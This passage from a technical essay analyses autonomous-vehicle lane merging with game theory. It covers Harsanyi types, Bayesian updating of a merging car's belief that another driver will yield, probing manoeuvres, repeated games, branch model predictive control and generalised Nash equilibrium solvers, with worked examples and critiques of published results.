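John Harsanyi developed the standard way to analyse such games in the late 1960s. The Harsanyi transformation adds an imaginary first move, in which "nature" randomly draws the conflict driver's type. Each type has its own payoffs. The conflict driver knows their own type, but the merging driver knows only the probability of each type. Uncertainty about the conflict driver's payoffs then becomes uncertainty about a chance event, which the merging driver can handle by calculating expected payoffs.

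According to Kang and Rakha, Talebpour and co-authors applied the transformation to both mandatory and discretionary lane changes. The Talebpour model, from 2015, assumes a connected environment, in which vehicles exchange messages. The need to change lanes is a natural choice of type, because a driver in the target lane often can't tell whether the car alongside has to move over or would merely like to. Ali, Zheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *A game theory-based approach for modelling mandatory lane-changing behaviour* that real-time information about nearby traffic can help drivers change lanes. But a message that reports speed and position doesn't include whether the driver intends to yield.

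The conflict driver in the running example is one type, which we can call ordinary. This driver gets 2 for going first, 0 for yielding to a car that goes, −1 if both yield and −10 if neither does. A timid driver might dislike racing for the gap so much that going first is worth −2, which makes yielding better whatever the merging vehicle does. A driver late for a flight might value yielding at −12, and so does better by holding the lane whatever the merging vehicle does.

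### The threshold for merging

To decide, the merging vehicle needs only q, the probability that the conflict vehicle yields, averaged over the types. As in the mixed equilibrium, the expected payoff is 13q − 10 for merging and −q for waiting. These are equal at q = 5/7 (about 0.71), so the vehicle should merge if its estimate of q is higher and wait if it is lower.

Knowing the mix of drivers on the road does not always determine whether the merging vehicle should go. Suppose 40 per cent of drivers are timid, 20 per cent are in a hurry and 40 per cent are ordinary. If ordinary drivers expect the merging vehicle to go, they yield, so the probability of yielding, q, is 0.8 and the merging vehicle should go. If they expect it to wait, they hold their place, q is 0.4, and it should wait. Both outcomes are Bayesian equilibria, in which every type's action is its best reply given the probabilities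 of the other player's types. To predict more accurately whether the other vehicle will yield, the merging vehicle needs evidence about that particular driver.

### Updating the estimate

Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose that drivers who are going to yield slow down within half a second 80 per cent of the time, and drivers who are not do so 20 per cent of the time. If the merging vehicle starts with a belief of 0.5 and sees the other car slow, the new belief is

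q = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80.

That is above 0.71, so one observation is enough to justify merging. If the car doesn't slow, the same rule gives 0.20.

The calculation is simpler using the odds, q/(1 − q). Each deceleration multiplies the odds by 80/20 = 4. Merging is worthwhile when the odds exceed the crash loss divided by the merging vehicle's gain from going first plus its loss if both hesitate, here 10/(3 + 1) = 2.5.

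| Crash loss | Threshold for q | Threshold in odds | Decelerations needed from a belief of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 25 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 250 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.9996 | 2,500 | 6 |

In the mixed equilibrium, both vehicles soon waited almost every time as the crash loss increased. A vehicle that updates its belief about whether the other will yield needs only one or two more observations for each tenfold increase in that loss. Belief updating therefore describes how cars join motorways far better than the mixed equilibrium does.

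The observations must be independent, though. Ten readings of one brake application, taken a tenth of a second apart, are close to a single observation, and software that treated them as independent would reach odds of a million to one within a second. During three independent observations of half a second each, the merging car covers 30 of the 60 metres left on the ramp.

### Leader or follower

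The planner in *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* treats the other driver's role as the hidden type. A leader intends to go first, and a follower intends to yield. Unlike in a Stackelberg game, the follower does not see the leader's move, so it chooses the motion whose worst possible result is least bad. The leader assumes the other driver will do this and picks the best reply. The roles don't depend on which car is ahead, and even a leader in this model slows down if the merging vehicle is about to run out of lane and move across anyway.

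At each time step, the software does the following:

1. It predicts the conflict vehicle's next position and speed twice, once as a leader and once as a follower. A neural network trained to imitate the game's solutions makes these predictions, because solving the game afresh would take too long.
2. It compares both predictions with what the car did. The smaller the error, the higher the likelihood of that role.
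3. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule, starting from 0.5.
4. It searches 162 possible motions for the merging vehicle, some of which begin a lane change later or abandon one halfway. It picks the one with the highest expected reward among those whose risk of an unsafe state, added up over the nearby cars, is at most 10 per cent.
5. It carries out the first moment of that motion and starts again.

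The risk limit sets how confident the software must be that the other vehicle will yield before it merges. If there is one conflict vehicle and merging is unsafe only when that vehicle is a leader, the software may merge once it assigns a probability of at least 0.9 to that vehicle being a follower. In the running example, a crash loss of 36 would set the same threshold, and the merging vehicle would need to see the other vehicle decelerate twice instead of once.

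In simulations with three main-road cars that used the same game model, the software identified the cars' roles correctly. It slowed after about a second and merged behind them when all three were leaders, and it sped up and merged ahead when all three were followers. The researchers then substituted cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model, which involves no game. In one run, every car followed the vehicle ahead at a relaxed distance and none was set to yield. The software wrongly classified the second car as a probable follower, but the gap in front of that car was large enough for a safe merge.

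The last test put the software in place of the merging driver in 198 merges recorded on US Highway 101. It completed 193, ran out of lane in four and collided in one. The other cars kept to their recorded paths whatever the software did. This made the test harder when the software did something unexpected, because no car would brake in response, but easier when a car had slowed for the human driver, because it opened the same gap for the software. The 97.5 per cent success rate is therefore better evidence that the software finds gaps than that it judges willingness to yield. Each decision took a quarter of a second on average, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels about five metres.

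### Estimating aggressiveness

Aggressiveness varies by degree, unlike a role, which has only two possible values. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* represents aggressiveness as a weight between 0 and 1 in the main-road driver's payoff. A higher weight means the driver cares more about saving time and less about gentle acceleration.

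The game itself replaces a single calculated choice with gradual adjustment, in which the probability of an action grows for as long as that action pays better than the alternative. For the merging vehicle's probability of yielding,

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × (payoff from yielding − payoff from going),

and q follows the same rule with the conflict vehicle's payoffs. In the running example, starting from p = q = 0.5, both probabilities rise at first. Then q passes 5/7, going becomes the merging vehicle's better action, and the process runs on until the merging vehicle always goes and the conflict vehicle always yields.

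The software finds the weight much as a player finds a number in a game of higher and lower. It starts with the range from 0 to 1, guesses 0.5 and works out what a driver with that weight should do. If the game predicts yielding and the car speeds up, the driver is more aggressive than the guess, so the software raises the bottom of the range. If the game predicts acceleration and the car fails to speed up, it lowers the top. The next guess is the middle of the new range. (The printed commentary reverses the meaning of q, but the steps themselves agree with the payoff table.)

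This is simpler than Bayes' rule but recovers less well from misleading observations. The range can only shrink, so a driver who brakes once for an unrelated reason counts as more cautious from then on.

The researchers tested the method in simulation with five main-road cars travelling at 10 metres per second. In one scenario, the merging vehicle accelerated after about two seconds to see whether the car behind the gap would yield. Half a second later that car accelerated instead of yielding, so the merging vehicle revised its estimate and merged ahead of a more cautious driver farther back. When the driver behind the first gap was cautious, the merging vehicle went in ahead at once.

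In 100 runs of the first scenario, the evolutionary planner and a planner based on a Nash equilibrium had no collisions, a planner based on a Stackelberg equilibrium had one, and another game-theoretic planner had six. The evolutionary planner also had the longest average time to collision, 6.2 seconds against 4.5 to 5.9 for the others, and it slowed the last main-road car least. But zero collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent. The simulated drivers also kept one style throughout, as the method assumes, and the rival planners solved different games, so the comparison doesn't show how much estimating the style contributed.

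### Attention, intention and signals

Some drivers fail to yield because they haven't noticed the merging car. *Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users* (Bitar, Solernou Crusat and Watling, 2024) includes these distracted drivers as a separate type. In its game, the other driver first allows or blocks the merge, and the merging driver then joins or waits. After a merge, a cooperative driver follows at a normal distance and a punitive one tailgates. A distracted driver may carry on for several seconds as if the road were clear.

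The merging driver initially assigns a probability of 0.45 to the other driver being cooperative, 0.30 to punitive and 0.25 to distracted. The probability for distracted is deliberately high to make the effects visible. Implicit signals are changes of speed, and explicit signals are eye contact and gestures. Applying Bayes' rule to the model's likelihoods gives the following sequence of probabilities.

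| Evidence so far | Cooperative | Punitive | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| The car slows | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Its driver also makes eye contact | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Its driver also makes a friendly gesture | 0.90 | 0.10 | below 0.01 |

In this model, slowing is weak evidence of cooperation, because a cooperative driver is only 1.5 times as likely to slow as a punitive one. Eye contact shows that a driver is paying attention but not what the driver intends, and the gesture best distinguishes friendly drivers from hostile ones. A missing signal can also be informative. If the merging driver first learns that eye contact is impossible, the probability that the other driver is distracted rises from 0.25 to 0.76. However, many of the likelihoods come from a pilot simulation, not from observing drivers.

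Bitar and his co-authors ran 30,000 simulated encounters without signals, with implicit signals only, and with both implicit and explicit signals. In the harder version, neither driver knew the other's preferences, such as how hard they were willing to brake. Crashes fell from 14 without signals to 12 with implicit signals and 9 with both kinds, while near misses rose from 63 without signals to 74 in each of the other two conditions. The researchers suggest that better information encouraged merging drivers to take more risks, but calculated ones. The crash counts are too small to support firm conclusions. The gains in average payoff are more reliable, and both drivers benefited although each sought only their own.

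Signals in this model carry no penalty, and the merging driver always reads them correctly. The model also fixes how often each type of driver sends each signal, so a driver who means to block cannot choose to signal friendliness. *To Signal or Not to Signal?* (Bitar et al., 2026) lets the merging driver choose whether to indicate or to give no signal and try to force the merge by surprise. Merging drivers did better with this choice than when they always had to signal, and encounters became safer for both sides. But a driver who hides the intention to merge cannot see how the other driver would have responded to it.

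### Probing

If the merging vehicle makes no move to leave the ramp, drivers who would yield and drivers who wouldn't may both hold their speed, and the vehicle can't tell them apart by watching. It can probe by making a small, reversible move, such as edging towards the lane marking or accelerating briefly, so that the two kinds of driver behave differently. Control engineers call this dual control, because the same action moves the vehicle and gathers information.

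In the running example, at a belief of 0.5, the merging vehicle does best to wait, with an expected payoff of −0.5. Suppose a probe produces the four-to-one difference in braking. The other car then slows half the time, in which case merging has an expected payoff of 0.4; otherwise the vehicle waits, with an expected payoff of −0.2. The average is 0.1, so the probe raises the expected payoff by 0.6, before subtracting any losses it causes. If the probe had more than about a 6 per cent chance of ending in the −10 outcome, the vehicle would do better without it.

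With a crash loss of 100, a single probe is worth nothing, because the vehicle would wait however the other vehicle responded. A planner that looks only one probe ahead would therefore never start probing, even though three probes in a row are again worth about 0.6.

Several recent planners choose probes automatically. The planner in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) selects the move expected to leave the least uncertainty about the other driver, measured by entropy. With two possible driver types, entropy is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0.72 bits when one has a probability of 0.80. In *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a simulated vehicle accelerated briefly after 0.6 seconds, saw the response and merged ahead of the other car, while planners that did not probe merged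 behind it. The software used its probing planner for only 8.6 per cent of that run, then switched to others, including one that keeps a plan ready for each possible response. In a similar merge in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026), the vehicle probed at 0.8 seconds and the other car yielded. Each merge was a single episode, so neither shows how often probing succeeds.

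*Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) reports trials with small-scale cars on a track. Only one of two traffic cars was friendly, and the merging car had about 15 metres to find out which. The friendly car's human operator widened the gap if and only if the merging car tried to enter it. Planners that probed for this reaction merged more often than one that waited for a gap to open, but they accelerated and steered more. Motorway drivers' reactions are usually much less clear than this operator's.

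A probe also uses up road. If the merging vehicle probes for half a second and the other driver takes another half second to react, 20 of the 60 metres on the ramp are gone. The other driver may respond by closing the gap, or may take the probe for a real merge and brake hard in front of the traffic behind. A probe can also change the behaviour it is meant to reveal. A driver who yields to a car edging across the line may be cautious by nature, or may have lost the option of going first. The difference hardly matters for this merge, but it does if the software goes on to treat the driver as cautious.

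### Where the judgement fails

Conflict drivers can exploit a merging vehicle that backs down whenever they look determined. In the running example, a driver who would yield if pressed can raise their payoff from 0 to 2 by speeding up so that the merging car backs down. If half of the yielders who would have slowed down learn to bluff this way, a deceleration is only twice as likely from a yielder as from anyone else. After one deceleration, the belief that the driver will yield should then be 0.67, which is below the threshold for merging. Software that still uses the old likelihood ratio computes 0.80 and merges.

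Bayes' rule also cannot discover a driver type that the designer left out. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* estimates the other driver's role by comparing two predictions and rescaling them so that the probabilities add up to one. If a distracted driver's motion is three standard deviations from what a follower should do and four from what a leader should do, neither prediction fits, but the formula still gives a 0.97 probability that the driver is a follower, which is enough to satisfy the 10 per cent risk limit. A designer can guard against this by checking how well the better prediction fits and making the vehicle wait if it fits badly.

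Drivers can also change their minds during a merge, but the role estimate and the evolutionary game both assume that a driver's type stays fixed. After five decelerations the odds of yielding are about 1,000 to 1, and bringing them back below the merge threshold of 2.5 would take five contrary observations. If the software includes a 2 per cent chance at each step that the driver has switched type, two contrary observations are enough. The general form of the role estimate can include such switching, but its designers set the chance to zero.

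## Repeated decisions and continuous motion during a merge

A merge lasts several seconds, and the payoffs change as both vehicles change speed. A planner can account for this by solving the yielding game again at short intervals, but its decisions may flip back and forth if it solves each game without regard to the previous solution.

### Decisions that flip

Random choice causes the most obvious flips between going and waiting. In the mixed equilibrium of the running example, the merging vehicle yields with probability 10/13. Software that draws a new random number every half second would switch decisions between consecutive draws 36 per cent of the time. Over six draws, or about three seconds, it would switch at least once in 79 per cent of encounters. A car driven this way would edge towards the lane marking, turn back and start again, and the driver behind could not tell what it was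 going to do.

The outcome of a game with a pure equilibrium can also flip when the cars are close to the boundary between two outcomes. In the game that Kang and Rakha fitted to recorded merges, when main-road traffic moves at 80 km/h and the conflict vehicle is 10 metres behind, the merging vehicle waits and the conflict vehicle blocks if the merging vehicle is at least 10 km/h slower. If it is no more than 7 km/h slower, it merges and the conflict vehicle yields. Between those speeds, the merging vehicle goes and the conflict vehicle blocks. A change of about 3 km/h, which a touch of the pedal or a sensor error could produce, is therefore enough to reverse the order. With a spacing of 20 metres, the merging vehicle goes first even when it is 20 km/h slower, so the flips occur mainly in tight gaps.

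### Adding up payoffs over time

Kang and Rakha designed a repeated game to make these decisions steadier. The two drivers play the same game every half second until the merge. The merging driver can merge, wait or overtake, and the conflict driver can yield or block. Kang and Rakha left out lane changes by the conflict vehicle, because main-road drivers who move over usually do so before the merging section.

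Most of the payoff comes from a safety score between −1 and 1, which is the average of one number based on the time to collision and another based on the time gap. The model compares both times with three seconds or the time left on the ramp, whichever is shorter. On the example ramp, the score for the gap behind is about −0.3, so the conflict driver's safety payoff is −0.3 for yielding and 0.3 for blocking. The merging driver's payoff for changing lane has an extra term that rises from 0 towards 1 as the lane runs out. Each of the six outcomes has its own weights for each driver, so there are 26 numbers to estimate.

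The repeated game adds up each outcome's payoffs over all the rounds so far:

U(T) = u(1) + δu(2) + δ²u(3) + … + δ^(T−1)u(T)

Here u(t) is the payoff in round t, and δ is the rate factor. Recent rounds count more than early ones if δ is above 1 and less if it is below 1. In the invented example below, the conflict driver's action stays fixed, and a positive number means that merging now is better than waiting.

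| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of merging in this round alone | 2 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Running total with δ = 1.4 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.6 | −5.7 |
| Running total with δ = 0.6 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

A driver who looks only at the current round changes their mind every time. With δ = 1.4, a payoff that is one second old counts about half as much as a new one, so the driver ignores the small dip in round 2 but responds to the large one in round 4. With δ = 0.6, the driver still wants to merge in round 4 because the payoff from the first round dominates.

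Kang and Rakha's drivers only look back. In a repeated game as game theorists usually define it, players look ahead and may cooperate now to avoid retaliation later. The method is closer to smoothing a noisy measurement than to negotiation, because the totals include outcomes that never happened, so a driver who has blocked three times affects the next decision only through the car's position and speed.

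### Does the memory improve predictions?

Kang and Rakha fitted the game to merges that the NGSIM programme recorded on US Highway 101 in Los Angeles in June 2005. They classified the drivers' actions in 1,504 decisions based on the gap the merging driver chose and the spacing the conflict driver left. They estimated the weights from the 685 decisions in the first half hour, using the two-level scheme Liu and co-authors introduced in 2007, and tested the model on the other 819, from the next 15 minutes.

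| Model | Correct on test data |
|---|---|
| One-shot game with the researchers' earlier payoffs | 75.8% |
| One-shot game with the new payoffs | 88.0% |
| Repeated game, δ = 0.6 | 80.5% |
| Repeated game, δ = 1.0 | 85.4% |
| Repeated game, δ = 1.4 | 86.9% |
| Repeated game, δ = 1.6 | 86.5% |

Kang and Rakha report roughly 86 per cent accuracy for their model. This is a clear improvement on their earlier work, but the improvement comes from the new payoffs. The one-shot game made 98 errors and the best repeated game made 107, so adding memory did not help predict drivers' decisions. Kang and Rakha accept that the recordings can't show a benefit from memory, because most of the merges were cooperative and a few kinds of decision dominate the data.

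The fitted weights also vary widely with δ. When the conflict driver yields, the weight on the lane running out is 1.0 with δ = 1.0, 97.1 with δ = 1.4 and 2.8 with δ = 1.6, but accuracy on the test data changes by less than two percentage points. None of these weights is therefore a reliable measure of how much drivers care about the lane running out.

The evidence for using a repeated game therefore comes from simulation. Kang and Rakha simulated five merges with a 250-metre acceleration lane. In the three where one order was clearly better, the one-shot and repeated games produced almost the same behaviour. In a fourth, similar to the ramp example, the merging car was travelling at 72 km/h, 14 metres ahead of a car in traffic moving at 85 km/h. In the repeated game, the merging driver first tried to merge while the other driver blocked, then switched to waiting at the third decision, one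 second and 20 metres after the first.

In the fifth merge, the cars were only 7.5 metres apart. The repeated game kept the merging driver waiting until the conflict vehicle had passed, while the one-shot game switched back and forth between merging and waiting. In both games, the merging car ended up in the same gap behind the conflict vehicle. Adding up payoffs can therefore remove the switching, which matters for a traffic simulator. But the drivers in these close contests drew their actions at random from mixed equilibria, so a simple rule against changing the decision within a second might have worked as well.

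### Turning the game into a motion plan

A repeated game still produces only a choice such as "merge", which a separate controller has to turn into acceleration and steering. *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2023) connects the two steps. Its planner extends the earlier planner that chose the equilibrium with the lowest total cost.

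The software first lists the merging vehicle's options. The vehicle can stay in its lane, aim for the gap ahead of the nearest main-road car, or aim for the gap behind that car. For each gap, it can keep its lane position, change lanes, or probe by driving along a line between the two lanes. It makes one such decision per second over five seconds. The number of possible sequences grows quickly, so the software discards those that change decisions too often or include moves a normal driver would not make.

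Zhang and colleagues assume that, for each gap, the merging vehicle and only one other car, the one behind the gap (the conflict vehicle), influence each other. Cars farther back only follow the car ahead. This avoids making every nearby car a separate player, as a full game would. Each gap has a different conflict vehicle, so solving the game determines both the gap and the conflict vehicle. The main-road cars together form the second player, which can either assert or yield.

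For each pair of options, the software simulates all the cars and adds up the costs. The conflict vehicle brakes according to the Intelligent Driver Model, but the formula uses a stretched distance:

stretched distance = true distance × β^(2 × sideways distance / lane width)

The number β measures unwillingness to yield. Suppose the merging car is 15 metres ahead. A driver with β = 2 reacts as if it were 60 metres ahead when it is a full lane away, 30 metres when it is halfway across, and 15 metres once it is in the lane. A driver with β = 1 reacts to the true distance from the start. A driver who asserts therefore brakes late. The simulation includes no drivers, such as distracted ones, who fail to brake for a car directly ahead.

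The costs cover safety, speed, comfort, progress towards the lane and uncertainty about the other driver. The software also updates a belief about whether the conflict vehicle will yield, using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the conflict vehicle's cost for each action by one minus the probability of that action. With a 90 per cent belief in yielding, the cost of yielding shrinks to a tenth of its original value and the cost of asserting to nine tenths. The game then predicts yielding unless its original cost was more than nine times that of asserting. The belief therefore changes the conflict vehicle's assumed preferences, whereas in an ordinary Bayesian calculation it would weight the merging vehicle's own payoffs. In the chosen equilibrium, an action predicted with 90 per cent probability is treated as certain.

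### A plan with a branch for each response

The second stage of the planner allows for errors in the prediction. Model predictive control plans a few seconds of motion, carries out the first moment, and then plans again. An ordinary version plans for one forecast of the other car's motion. A robust version looks for a single motion that is safe whatever the other car does, but such a motion may not exist on a short ramp.

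Branch model predictive control keeps a separate plan for each response the other car might make. All the plans start with the same command, because the vehicle doesn't yet know which response it will meet. The software minimises the probability-weighted average cost of the branches. Only the shared start has to be acceptable for every response. In a merge, one branch might move across ahead of a yielding car while another returns to the ramp.

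In the running example, if the conflict vehicle is equally likely to yield or not, the better fixed plan is to wait, with an expected payoff of −0.5. A plan to merge if the conflict vehicle yields and wait otherwise has an expected payoff of 1.5, provided the merging vehicle can tell in time whether the other will yield.

Zhang and colleagues' tree branches only once, after a single step of 0.1 seconds, and assumes that the vehicle then knows the other driver's choice. This is a strong assumption. In the running example, complete knowledge would raise the expected payoff by 2, but one imperfect probe raised it by only 0.6. The software replans ten times a second, and each new plan assumes that the vehicle will know the choice 0.1 seconds later, so it assigns no value to gathering information. This is presumably why the earlier stage includes uncertainty as a separate cost.

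### How the planner performed

Zhang and colleagues tested the planner on 100 four-second on-ramp scenes from INTERACTION, a public dataset of recorded driving. In one set of runs, the other cars replayed their recorded paths regardless of what the merging vehicle did. In another, the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other cars, so they could react to it.

| Planner | Collisions, replayed cars | Collisions, reacting cars | Final distance from centre of target lane, replayed cars |
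|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game with branching plan | 0 | 0 | 1.21 m |
| Nash game with a single plan | 0 | 0 | 1.20 m |
| Stackelberg game with a single plan | 1 | 0 | 1.13 m |
| Assumes the others always yield | 1 | 0 | 1.13 m |
| Potential game over sampled paths | 6 | 2 | 0.78 m |
| iLQGames, joint paths for all cars | 5 | 1 | 0.92 m |

The planners that collided most also got closest to the target lane, so the others were safer partly because they were more cautious. Many vehicles had not finished merging after four seconds, and the test does not show how many eventually would have. With only 100 scenes, the collision counts of the top four planners are too similar to rank them.

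The branching plan did help in one scene that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, in which a main-road car slowed for a second and then sped up. The planner that assumed the car would yield collided with it. The branching planner and the single-plan Nash planner both started to move across and then turned back, but the shortest time to collision was 4.1 seconds for the branching planner and 2.5 seconds for the Nash planner. On a laptop, the game took about 10.5 milliseconds to solve and the branching plan about 1.1 milliseconds on average.

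### Trajectories as strategies

Zhang and colleagues use a table of options to approximate a dynamic game, in which the players choose whole trajectories. Each vehicle i chooses its acceleration and steering at every step to

minimise Jᵢ(x, uᵢ)

subject to the laws of its own motion and the shared constraint h(x) ≤ 0.

Here uᵢ is vehicle i's sequence of commands, x is the motion of all the vehicles, and Jᵢ is vehicle i's cost, such as lost time and discomfort. The constraint h(x) ≤ 0 keeps any two vehicles from coming too close. Unlike in an ordinary game, each player's options depend on what the others choose, because a merging vehicle cannot move into a space that the conflict vehicle is about to occupy. A set of trajectories is a generalised Nash equilibrium if it satisfies the constraint and no vehicle can reduce its cost by changing only its own trajectory while still satisfying the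 constraint. Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026) set out this definition for two vehicles in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*.

Because the constraint rules out collisions, the model doesn't need a numerical value for a crash, a number that strongly affected the two-by-two tables. The model also excludes the outcome in which neither vehicle yields, so it can't give a probability of a crash.

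No action called "yield" appears in this game. A small version of the ramp example shows where yielding ends up. Suppose each car holds one acceleration for three seconds, its cost is the square of that acceleration, and the cars must be at least 9 metres apart at the end. Let aₘ and a꜀ be the accelerations of the merging and conflict vehicles in metres per second squared. The cars would just touch after three seconds if neither reacted, so, ignoring the end of the ramp, there are two ways to meet the constraint:

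- the merging vehicle is ahead if aₘ − a꜀ is at least 2
- the conflict vehicle is ahead if a꜀ − aₘ is at least 4, since it also has to clear the length of both cars.

If the merging vehicle accelerates at 1 and the conflict vehicle brakes at 1, neither can do less without breaking the constraint, so this is an equilibrium. The pair in which the conflict vehicle brakes at 2 and the merging vehicle does nothing is also an equilibrium, as is every division in between. In other equilibria the conflict vehicle goes first, for example by accelerating at 2 while the merging vehicle brakes at 2. Yielding therefore involves both the order in which the cars go and the share of the adjustment that each makes, but a two-by-two table shows only the order.

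Each vehicle's share of the adjustment depends on a multiplier, the weight that the vehicle gives to the collision-avoidance constraint. If the two multipliers are equal, the cars in this example divide the adjustment equally. Many solvers impose equal multipliers because this leaves fewer solutions to search, but it assumes that both drivers feel the same pressure to avoid a collision.

### Why a solver returns one equilibrium

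Most fast solvers improve an initial guess step by step. In the small example, pairs of accelerations with aₘ − a꜀ between −4 and 2 break the constraint. These pairs separate the solutions where the merging vehicle goes first from those where the conflict vehicle does. A solver that starts on one side usually stays there, so the initial guess can determine which vehicle goes first, much as the assumed leadership order did in Khan and colleagues' convoy merge.

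Two vehicles that run separate solvers can therefore each find a correct equilibrium, but not the same one. Suppose the merging vehicle follows an equilibrium in which it accelerates at 1 and the conflict vehicle brakes, while the conflict vehicle follows one in which it accelerates at 2 and the merging vehicle brakes. After three seconds they are side by side.

In *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that starting positions can change the outcome. They simulated a fast car behind a slow one on a two-lane road, with a third car of intermediate speed in the other lane. They ran two versions with the same costs and target speeds but different starting positions. In one, the fast car overtook and returned to its lane. In the other, returning would have put it too close to the slow car, so it stayed in the overtaking lane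 and the intermediate car moved over to let it by.

A solver can also stop at a point that isn't an equilibrium. The usual Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions test only whether small changes have no immediate effect on a vehicle's cost, which can also be true where the cost is at a peak. Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, add a check for whether each vehicle is at a minimum and a correction that pushes the solver away from many false solutions. In tests on merges of two to eight cars, with up to ten random starting guesses, the method found a confirmed local equilibrium in every case with two to seven cars and in 98 per cent of cases with eight. They conclude that the starting guess is the main limitation. The check confirms only that no small change would help a vehicle, so a large one, such as going ahead instead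 of behind, might still be better.

### Solvers in 2026

A planner has to solve the game many times during a merge, so computation time is a practical limit. The next table lists the computation times that researchers report on real or simulated vehicles, and its last column gives the distance a car travels in that time at 20 metres per second.

| Solver | Vehicles | Time | Compared with | Distance |
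|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' matrix game and branching plan | Merging car and up to three others | About 12 ms | Five other planners | 0.2 m |
| Naidja and colleagues' particle swarm | 2 | 20 to 49 ms | Different problem sizes only | 0.4 to 1 m |
| Zhang and Tsiotras' Newton solver | 4 miniature race cars | Typically under 130 ms | ALGAMES and iLQGames, in simulation | 2.6 m |
| PDO-Split | 8 miniature race cars | Under 200 ms | Earlier Newton-type and step-by-step solvers, in simulation | 4 m |

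Zhang, Guan and Tsiotras (2026) introduced the last of these in *PDO-Split*. The times come from different problems and computers, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In direct comparisons, Zhang and Tsiotras's solver was faster than ALGAMES and iLQGames, two established solvers, for every number of cars from two to eight. PDO-Split also outperformed existing solvers, especially with more cars. Its benchmarks place cars unusually close together, which makes the games harder to solve than those in most traffic.

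In the particle swarm, each particle is a candidate pair of trajectories. The software finds the most that each car could gain by changing its plan alone, and the particle's score is the sum of these two gains. The score is zero at an equilibrium, like the total in the quadratic programme for the two-by-two game. But the software tries only a random sample of alternatives, so a score of zero means only that no sampled alternative was better. Naidja and colleagues tested the system on a real Renault Zoé that met a human driver at an intersection without signals. They describe two crossings, both without conflict or unnecessary stops, but neither was a merge.

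### A merge with almost no conflict

PDO-Split is fast because it exploits the fact that its test problems are potential games. In a potential game, there is a single function Φ for all players, and whenever one player alone changes its choice, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's own payoff. A choice of actions that maximises Φ is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and a solver can find it as if one controller were driving every car.

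The running example is a potential game once the conflict vehicle's payoffs have been multiplied by 14/13, which doesn't affect its best choices. The function is:

| Φ | Conflict vehicle yields | Conflict vehicle does not yield |
|---|---|---|
| Merging vehicle yields | 0 | 3.2 |
| Merging vehicle does not yield | 4 | −6.8 |

Both pure equilibria are peaks of Φ, and the merging vehicle goes first at the higher one. The drivers still disagree about who should go first, so a game can have a single stand-in objective even when the players' interests conflict. Φ also differs from the drivers' total welfare. In Hu and colleagues' model, the function gives the cost of two cars being close half the weight it has in the cars' combined costs. If the cars affect each other equally, the equilibrium it selects has at most twice the total cost of full cooperation.

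Hu and colleagues also study what happens when cars affect each other unequally, as a lorry and a small car might. Their single function then gives only an approximate equilibrium, with an error that grows with the inequality. Rescaling each vehicle's costs can shrink or remove this error. In their model, rescaling always removes it for two vehicles that both affect each other. With three or more, it does so only if the strengths of influence multiply to the same number in both directions around every loop of vehicles. In a simulation of nine vehicles that failed this condition, one vehicle could have cut its cost by 65 per cent by changing only its own plan. After rescaling, no vehicle could have cut its cost by as much as 4 per cent this way.

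PDO-Split measures how close a game is to having a single objective. Its solver uses a matrix that records how a change in each car's plan affects every car's incentives. If the matrix is symmetric, any two cars affect each other's incentives in the same way, and the game has a single objective, at least locally. The solver splits the matrix into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A, and γ measures the size of S⁻¹A. The solver first uses S alone, then corrects for A in repeated passes, each of which multiplies the error by about γ.

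In the six-car merging benchmark, γ averaged 4.3 × 10⁻⁸. Less than a ten-millionth of the error remains after the first solve, so the solver is in effect minimising one shared objective. In the racing benchmark, γ averaged 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, so racing is also close to a potential game by this measure. The racing value is about 5,000 times the merging value, though *PDO-Split* describes the difference as two orders of magnitude.

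Zhang, Guan and Tsiotras take the merging figure as a sign that cooperation dominates merging. The way researchers build these benchmarks offers a simpler explanation. In the version by Zhang and Tsiotras, each car minimises a cost that penalises leaving the target lane, departing from a reference speed, and using the pedals and steering. The cost also subtracts a multiple of the other cars' forward positions, which they describe as an incentive to overtake or keep a lead. But at a Nash equilibrium each car treats the other cars' paths as fixed, so the term as printed is a constant that cannot change the car's plan or add competition.

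*PDO-Split* describes a similar small reward for keeping a lead but doesn't give its formula. A reward proportional to the lead would push each car forward equally hard whatever the others did, so it would add nothing to the antisymmetric part of the matrix. The other terms are already symmetric, because each car's private cost function depends only on its own motion and all the cars share one multiplier on the collision constraint. If the reward is proportional to the lead, the true value of γ is zero and 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ is rounding error.

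These benchmarks fairly test how fast a solver can find collision-free paths for many cars, but they test conflict only weakly. When the merging order is undecided, the main danger is that two cars act on different equilibria. This could not happen in the trials with miniature race cars, because one solver planned for all the cars. In a better test of conflict, each car would have its own planner and starting guess, and drivers could weigh safety differently.

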